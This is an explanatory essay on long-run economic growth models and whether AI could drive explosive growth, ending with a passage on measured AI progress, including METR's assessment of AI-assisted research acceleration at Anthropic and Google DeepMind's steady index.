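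Kremer extended the population series back a million years. He calculated the growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates and tested how it depended on population at the earlier date. A B of 1 would mean that the growth rate is proportional to population. With data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Another version of his test gave 1.03.

Roodman objects that Kremer's method treats the errors in different intervals as independent, even though a plague or a lucky invention in one century also changes growth in later centuries. He tested the method on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.55. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's method.

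### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes world output since two million BCE as a combination of three growth "modes" rather than a single accelerating curve. The modes are hunting, farming and industry, and each grows at a constant percentage rate. Total growth speeds up when a faster mode outgrows a slower one. Hanson's formula lets each changeover be abrupt or gradual.

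In Hanson's preferred fit, hunting doubled output every 224,000 years and farming every 909 years. Industry doubles it every 6.3 years, a growth rate of 11.6% a year. Farming became dominant around 4900 BCE in a fairly sharp transition. The transition to industry is so gradual that industry becomes dominant only in 2020. Hanson uses this to explain why the economy of his own time was growing much more slowly than 11.6% a year.

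Hanson then estimated how quickly output would double after another change of the same kind. Each mode in the fit grew roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before, if the growth of animal brains is counted as the mode before hunting. Dividing the latest mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought such a transition could happen within a century. His other version, a simple sum of four exponentials, gave next doubling times between about three weeks and four years.

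Hanson's fits had average errors of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's fits should be closer, because they had more adjustable numbers. The simple sum also required a mode with a 58-year doubling time that Hanson found hard to interpret. The forecast of the next mode is far less secure than the fit, because it is based on only three earlier changes, one of them in brain size instead of output.

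His preferred fit also predicted that world economic growth would climb gradually towards 11.6% a year. It should have reached between 5% and 6% by 2020, when the two modes would contribute equally and total growth would be the average of their rates. Actual growth averaged 3.6% in 2010–19, and the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026 is lower still.

### How Roodman adds chance

Roodman's paper, written in 2020 and posted as a preprint in 2026, uses one equation again but adds random events to it. Three things change output at every moment: systematic growth, which depends on the level of output through B; slow decay, as when people lose skills or knowledge; and a random shock, whose typical size also depends on the level of output.

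Unlike measurement errors, the shocks affect later output. A plague lowers output, which slows later growth and delays everything that follows. A lucky invention has the opposite effect. Roodman simulated twenty histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE. In one, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE.

He chose the values of B and the other parameters that make the real series most probable. He estimates B at 0.55 for GWP, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated histories that start from 2019 output reach infinity by 2047, and the 95% range for that median year is 16 years either side. The next table compares his estimates with the earlier ones.

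| Estimate | Series | B | Effect of a doubling in the level on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1–1958 | 1.01 | 2.0 times |
| Kremer | Population, 1 million BCE–1960 | 1.22 | 2.3 times |
| Roodman | Population, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 0.56 | 1.5 times |
| Roodman | GWP, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 0.55 | 1.5 times |

Part of the difference arises because the first two estimates stop before population growth began to fall, while Roodman's include the decline.

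The start date matters even more for some results. If the data start in 10,000 BCE, the fitted model makes an eventual explosion almost certain from the start. If they start in one million BCE, it implies a 98% chance that early humans' output would never take off. Roodman prefers the later start because the oldest figures are the most speculative and because language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. The median year in which projected output becomes infinite varies less, from 2041 to 2073 across his four choices of start date and data spacing, and from 2043 to 2050 when he raises or lowers the ancient figures by their margins of error.

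### What the fit does and does not show

Roodman's statistical test firmly rejects a single constant growth rate for all of history, but few people hold that view. The test does not compare his model with one in which the growth rate jumped two or three separate times.

The actual series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but the model's parameters were fitted to that same series. Roodman therefore ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data before each date and calculating how likely the next figure was. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, so growth from 1700 to 1820 was faster than in about 95% of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and those since 1960 have been at low percentiles. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would be mixed at random. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century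 growth probably broke with the past, and that growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than his model implies.

The model does much worse with GWP per person, which is closer to a measure of technology. Average income hardly changed for millennia and then rose steeply, which is hard to reproduce using one equation with fixed parameters. In the median simulation, GWP per person reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

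The date of 2047 also depends on an assumption about the present growth rate. If one ignores the shocks and the decay, the equation gives

years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Roodman's model calculates the growth rate from the level of output instead of using the observed rate. For an economy as large as the world's in 2019, the calculated rate is about 7% a year. The formula then gives 1/(0.55 × 0.07), or about 26 years, until output becomes infinite, which is close to his median. Actual growth in 2019 was about half as fast, at 3.5%. Starting from that rate with the same B, output would become infinite in 52 years, in about 2071, or later if growth did not begin to accelerate at once.

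The date has also moved later as new data arrived. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it sixteen years later, to 2047. DeLong's series, which also ended in 2000, put it in 2022.

### Garfinkel's objections

The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence behind these models in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He tested the claim, which he takes from Kremer, that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well.

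Much of Garfinkel's case concerns the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000–400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used, including population estimates based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. These suggest separate bursts of growth as farming developed in different regions. A world total can hide this pattern. If ten regions each doubled their population in a different millennium, the total would rise throughout the ten thousand years, even though each region's population was flat for nine of the ten millennia.

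Better records from Britain are consistent with Garfinkel's view, since Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth there before about 1600. Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates the role of innovation in early growth, and he found that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data. He concludes that nobody knows much about growth rates before the modern era.

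The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply published with Garfinkel's essay, accepts that the population figures for the years 1–1500 are too poor to use, but notes that discarding them also removes some evidence against steady acceleration, because they show slower growth than a smooth accelerating curve would predict. He also distrusts the radiocarbon estimates, because changes in how people live also change what they leave behind. His main argument is that growth rose in several stages between 1500 and the 1960s, a period with better data, and that three exponential eras with sharp boundaries fit this pattern badly. But one long transition would also produce several stages, so this evidence doesn't show whether growth was already accelerating before 1500.

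Roodman replies that Garfinkel tested too narrow a claim. A growth rate proportional to output means that B equals 1, but growth is superexponential, and reaches infinity at a finite date, whenever B is greater than 0. Rejecting 1 therefore does not rule out Roodman's estimate of 0.55. He also objects that Garfinkel compares the models mostly by eye and does not state how large the random deviations from each one should be, without which any curve can be said to fit.

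This is a good answer to the argument about B = 1, but a positive B for all of history is still compatible with a one-off transition. Suppose growth had been 0.05% a year at every level of output before 1700 and 3% at every level afterwards. Large economies would still have grown faster than small ones over the whole record, so a fit would find B above 0, even though size had no effect on growth within either era. Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. He adds that an episodic history does not guarantee future stability, since Hanson's eras led to a more extreme forecast than the smooth curve did.

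### The end of the pattern after 1960

The growth rate of world output has not kept rising since about 1960. It averaged 5.0% a year in the 1960s, 3.8% in the 1970s and 3.1% in both the 1980s and 1990s. It recovered to 3.8% in 2000–10 and then averaged 3.6% until 2019. Output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled over that period, but it fell by more than a quarter.

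Slower population growth accounts for about half of the decline:

| Period | Growth in population | Growth in GWP per person | Growth in GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 2010–19 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The explanations offered by von Foerster and Kremer both depend on population. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who produced more output and more ideas. As countries became rich, parents had fewer children, and higher output no longer led to faster population growth. The economist Oded Galor, whose work Roodman draws on, attributes this change to technological progress, which had earlier sped up population growth. He argues that new methods of production raised the value of education, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

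Income per person also grew more slowly, even though China and other poor countries were catching up. It grew more slowly in the most technologically advanced countries than in the world as a whole.

### A pause or a permanent change

Roodman thinks it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". He notes that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He also finds acceleration easier to explain than steady growth. In standard economic models, growth stays constant only if the economist assumes that some input, usually technology or labour, grows at a constant rate regardless of the rest of the economy. When output can be reinvested in every input, including technology, growth usually accelerates or the economy shrinks.

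He does not expect output to become infinite, because new inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy. He treats the infinity as a sign that the human economy may be unstable in either direction. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, and output rises steeply and then collapses to almost nothing. The simulation shows that his equations allow a collapse, but not how likely one is, because he chose the rate of depletion for illustration.

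If Garfinkel is right that the Industrial Revolution was a single transition, there was never a long-run pattern of acceleration for growth to return to, and the steadier growth of recent decades needs no special explanation.

In all the models where growth depends on size, the length of a slowdown is better measured by how much output grew than by how many years passed. The slowdown of the first millennium lasted a thousand years, but output rose by only about half. Since 1960 output has doubled three times without any lasting rise in the growth rate. By this measure, the recent slowdown looks less like a pause than it does when counted as sixty years in a record of twelve thousand. If growth is to accelerate again while population growth continues to slow, something other than a growing number of people will have to turn extra output into extra inventions. Roodman considers AI the most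 plausible candidate.

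## What growth models say about acceleration

Economists use a standard equation to describe how research produces new technology, and it shows what AI would have to change for growth to speed up. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, introduced it in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its gain per year, R is research effort and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the yearly gain. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. It is negative if researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, so that each new advance takes more work.

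### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

If the number of researchers is constant, this becomes the first section's growth equation, with φ in place of 1 + B. Growth is additive when φ is 0, exponential when φ is 1 and hyperbolic when φ is above 1.

If φ is below 1, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ), which means that

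growth in technology = λ/(1−φ) × growth in research effort

The ratio λ/(1−φ) is the long-run return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. A common estimate for the whole economy is λ = 1 and φ = −2, which gives a return of one-third. In the table, technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year, and the number of researchers either stays constant or grows by 3% a year.

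| Year | Technology, constant researchers | Growth rate | Technology, growing researchers | Growth rate | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 1.36 | 0.4% | 1.65 | 1% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 0.25% | 2.72 | 1% | 20 |

On this view, an ever larger research effort produced America's steady growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) notes that the number of researchers grew exponentially for some 80 years while the growth rate of income per person stayed constant. Davidson expects growth to slow as population growth slows, unless something else adds to research. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) similarly raises the possibility that electricity, semiconductors and the internet kept growth at 2%, and that AI may be the next invention to do so.

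### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this account by measuring research productivity:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so the estimate also reflects spending on equipment. If growth stays at 2% while the effective number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved.

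Moore's law is a well-known case of falling research productivity. The density of computer chips kept doubling every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Across the American economy, it fell about 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving every 13 years. Research effort rose 23-fold in that period, while productivity growth slowed. Among publicly traded companies, more than 85% had declining research productivity, with an average decline of about 10% a year, according to *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017).

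Under Moore's law, ideas for denser chips became harder to find, but quite slowly relative to the increase in density. Density doubled about 21 times while the research needed rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling therefore took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.8 and a return to research of about 5. By contrast, with the economy-wide φ of −2, each doubling of technology takes eight times as many researchers as the one before.

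An economy-wide decline in research productivity could mean that researchers are working on a wider range of products, with fewer people on each. Bloom and colleagues studied single products partly to rule this out. Their figures have a different weakness, because chip companies also pay for research into speed, power use and new kinds of chip, and transistor density doesn't measure the results of that work.

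Part of the decline in research productivity also comes from measuring growth in percentages. American TFP has risen by nearly equal absolute amounts since 1947, so its percentage growth has slowed. But research effort has increased so much that the absolute gain per researcher has still become far smaller.

TFP can also slow because firms make poorer use of ideas, even if researchers are as inventive as before. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, separates finding ideas from using them by linking patents to the growth of the firms that own them. It finds that patents per researcher have risen and that the link from patents to growth has been fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patenting has declined. Patent counts depend on law and custom, so these findings do not prove that ideas are as easy to find as before. Still, they mean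 that the economy-wide return of one-third may be too low, because some of the slowdown it reflects may be unrelated to research.

### When automated research speeds up growth

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback from output to ideas that ended around 1880, when higher output stopped leading to larger populations. More ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas.

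The simplest version of the loop involves only AI software. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing. The research effort is then C × A, where C is the amount of computing. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

With computing fixed, the growth rate rises if λ + φ is greater than 1. For any φ below 1, this condition is the same as a return to research above 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. In the next table, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

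| Return to research | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 years | 8 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months. With the economy-wide return of one-third, full automation would bring a burst of progress that soon faded.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the return for AI software by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. If efficiency doubled every six months and the number of researchers every year, the return would be 2.

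Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months and concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which puts the return above 1.

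That estimate attributes to researchers some progress that may have come from the large increase in computing that AI companies used for experiments during those years. In a software-only explosion, the amount of computing would be fixed. Forethought regards this as one of two main obstacles, along with the months it takes to train each new model. It argues that better algorithms also let experiments and training run faster and with less computing, but this helps only if small experiments can replace large ones. The record of algorithms outside AI is also mixed, since close to half of the types in one survey barely improved over several decades.

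### Faster growth without infinity

In Jones's equation, every improvement feeds back immediately, but real AI systems improve in steps. Ord calls the length of one feedback cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Suppose each new generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and so on. After five years, or ten generations, efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^55, or about 36 million billion. The growth rate keeps rising, but efficiency is finite at every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. For efficiency to become infinite, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Even a fixed gain per generation is then enough.

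Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Designing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but those gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. He considers it plausible that automation would move growth from an exponential at human speed to a much faster one at machine speed, with superexponential growth only during the transition. Progress would then level off near some limit.

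This makes forecasting from early data difficult. Suppose an AI measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In the models economists usually use, such a rise implies that the measure will become infinite by some date. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would stay finite at every date. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring ten years of AI progress every year.

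### A fast sector and a slow one

Explosive progress in software would not necessarily cause explosive growth in the whole economy. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that the effect depends on how easily information can replace other things, such as labour, energy and materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but the share of their money they spend on it rises only if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the share falls.

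Nordhaus illustrates this with an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Let productivity grow by 20% a year in information and 1% a year in handicrafts, and let each begin with half of all spending. The relative price of information then falls by a factor of 1.2/1.01, or about 1.19, every year. The split of spending follows

spending on information / spending on handicrafts = (price of information / price of handicrafts)^(1−σ)

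where σ is the elasticity and both prices start at 1. With σ at 0.5, the ratio falls by about 8% a year. Total growth is roughly the average of the two growth rates, weighted by spending.

| Year | Information's share, σ = 0.5 | Total growth | Information's share, σ = 2 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 6.6% | 85% | 17.1% |
| 20 | 15% | 3.9% | 97% | 19.4% |
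| 30 | 7% | 2.3% | 99% | 19.9% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.3% | almost 100% | 20.0% |

With the low elasticity, total growth falls from 10.5% to 1.3%, although neither sector has slowed down. People have so much information that more of it hardly matters, and they spend nearly all their money on handicrafts. A milder version of this has happened in the United States, where information technology has stayed at roughly 3–4.5% of economic output since 1985, by Jones's figures, because falling prices have offset its spread.

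With the high elasticity, growth climbs towards 20% but never exceeds it. Nordhaus finds that growth can keep rising only if the substitution happens in production. If information capital, such as computers and software, can replace workers, the economy can use its output to build more information capital, which produces still more output. In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also rise ever faster, even though workers receive a shrinking share of income.

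### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus first examined American consumer spending on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending slightly, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology's share rose, however.

He then looked for signs that production was approaching a singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year.

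| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, with estimates close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | No |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but 20% growth is about a century away |
| Capital stock growing ever faster than output | No |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but 20% growth is more than a century away |
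| Rapid unmeasured progress outside information technology | No |

The dates come from extending trends. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% in about 2100.

The published version, Nordhaus (2021), reached the same conclusion. According to the forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?*, it includes two further signs, rapidly falling prices for capital goods and faster wage growth, but capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing. More recent data change little. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to figures used in a study by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, described below. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about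 2120. Productivity growth has recovered somewhat since 2019 but remains well below its post-war peak.

These tests are good evidence that no economic explosion had begun, but the projected dates are much less reliable. Extending a trend in a straight line assumes steady change, whereas the change speeds up in Nordhaus's model. The elasticity is also an average over past machines, and an AI system that could do most of a worker's tasks would substitute for labour far more easily than a lathe or a spreadsheet. Nordhaus sees no reason why the elasticity should stay constant.

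### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model this change by dividing production into many tasks. A machine can take over a task completely, but one task is a poor substitute for another. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of them:

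new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending on those tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 1%, or by 2% if σ were 0.5. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19%. This result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

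They estimate that automation played a large role in past growth. Within a given task, they estimate, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. By their estimate, if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. But their history of automation comes from ChatGPT, which listed tasks and estimated how far each was automated in different years. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap in productivity growth between machines and workers in private business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

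Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with Jones's equation for ideas, in which automation speeds up research as well as production. Their main case assumes that AI continues the past pattern of automation. The table shows how far income per person rises above a constant-growth path in successive versions. The last version comes from slides for a talk by Jones.

| Version | After 20 years | After 40 years |
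|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% |

The January version warned that the numbers would probably change. The general result is still that growth accelerates, but only from 2% a year to about 2.5% after several decades.

Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually perform every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. The two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Eventually, though, income becomes infinite if machines perform every task, while growth falls to 0.5% a year if some tasks still need people.

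In the long run, the outcome depends on the strength of the whole loop from output to ideas and back. Call this strength Φ. When total output grows by 1%, the research and automation it pays for raise output per person by Φ%. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth settles at

growth in output per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

The main case assumes a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year. That is surprisingly high for a cautious scenario, though the economy would approach this rate extremely slowly. The rate also depends heavily on both assumptions. It would be 9% with a Φ of 0.9, and zero with no population growth.

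Jones and Tonetti also simulate a break with the past, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, making Φ about 2. In the March version, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Actual American growth in the early 2020s was far from that path, so the dates are better read as counting years from the start of such a break.

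### How quickly the weak links could go

Jones believes even this scenario shows how slow an explosion would be. In the May version, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does.

Computing is Jones's main evidence for caution. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his estimate that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American growth has shown no lasting rise. In research, too, a computer can perform a calculation almost instantly, but Jones notes that people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. If AI research has weak links of its own, such as computing for experiments,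 the software explosion that Forethought describes would slow down.

Yet weak links limit the total rise in output more than the speed of that rise. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, unlimited productivity in tasks that account for 95% of spending would multiply output by 3.6. This would add about 3 percentage points a year to growth if it were spread over 40 years, or about 14 if it happened in ten.

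The dispute is therefore largely about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people performed 67% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so their share halved about every 40 years. In the scenario where automation breaks with the past, that share would at first halve about every 17 years. Growth of 30% by 2040 would require AI to take over the remaining tasks much faster than that, including physical work and the parts of research that people still do.

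## The measured pace of AI progress

If AI is beginning to speed up its own development, measurements of AI should show it well before national accounts do. Progress on several of these measurements sped up between 2024 and 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, estimates that one leading company now improves its models about twice as fast as it did until late 2025. Another leading company reports no significant change.

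### Four measures and their units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to build a model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that it doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months after that. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that it was growing four- to fivefold a year, which means doubling every five to six months. Computing per dollar has grown by only about 50% a year since the mid-2000s, so most of the increase must come from larger budgets.

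Algorithmic efficiency, the measure of AI software discussed in the previous section, doubled about every eight months for language models. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives "effective compute", which grew about 13-fold a year on these figures.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR pays experts to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the length of each task. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate at different task lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon is not the time a model spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

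*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the evidence in November 2026. The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate.

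The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 40 tests, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. It estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% better because the index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Progress is therefore measured in points per year rather than as a doubling time. Anthropic's own version of the index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to a trend quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026).

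| Measure | Latest pace | Doubling time | Earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4–5 times a year | 5–6 months | Doubling every 20 months before about 2010 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8 times a year, to 2023 | 8 months | – |
| Time horizon | 10 times a year | 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months, 2019–25 |
| Anthropic's capability index | 29 points a year | None | About half as many points before October 2025 |

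### A break in 2024

According to METR, a single exponential fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A year later, a single exponential was no longer the best description. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four capability measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to the data available at successive past dates and scored it mainly on how well it predicted the following six months.

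On the first three measures, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their line starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply. But on each measure, some curves that steepen continually fit nearly as well. The test is good evidence of a change in 2024, but much weaker evidence on whether the rate has kept rising since.

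WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it covers only about a year of models from before the change, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which lets developers train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may have been slower in fields where answers are harder to check.

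### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for a more recent change. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

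METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The 95% range is 1.5 to 2.8, and other choices of data and method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

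METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers.

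Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

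### One jump or a continuing speed-up

AI assistance may not be the main cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's public models show a similar acceleration only in late 2025, and neither company's rate of progress has doubled twice. Large-scale training of reasoning models could therefore explain both accelerations, if Anthropic adopted it later. In that case, each company moved once to a faster rate, and there is no feedback loop from AI assistance to extrapolate.

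The shape of Anthropic's record is also open to dispute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Mythos, a more capable kind of model, with no change in slope. In Mowshowitz's view, adding unreleased models rules this out and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Some acceleration beyond the jump is therefore likely, but a year of data leaves its size uncertain.

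### Google's steady index

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

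This evidence comes from one company's own index, and Google and Anthropic may use AI differently. It also fits poorly with a later interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both accounts could be right if this help has only recently begun to matter, or if it replaced other sources of progress that were weakening.

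AI appears less advanced in records of work inside companies than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends would predict.

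### How much AI helps researchers

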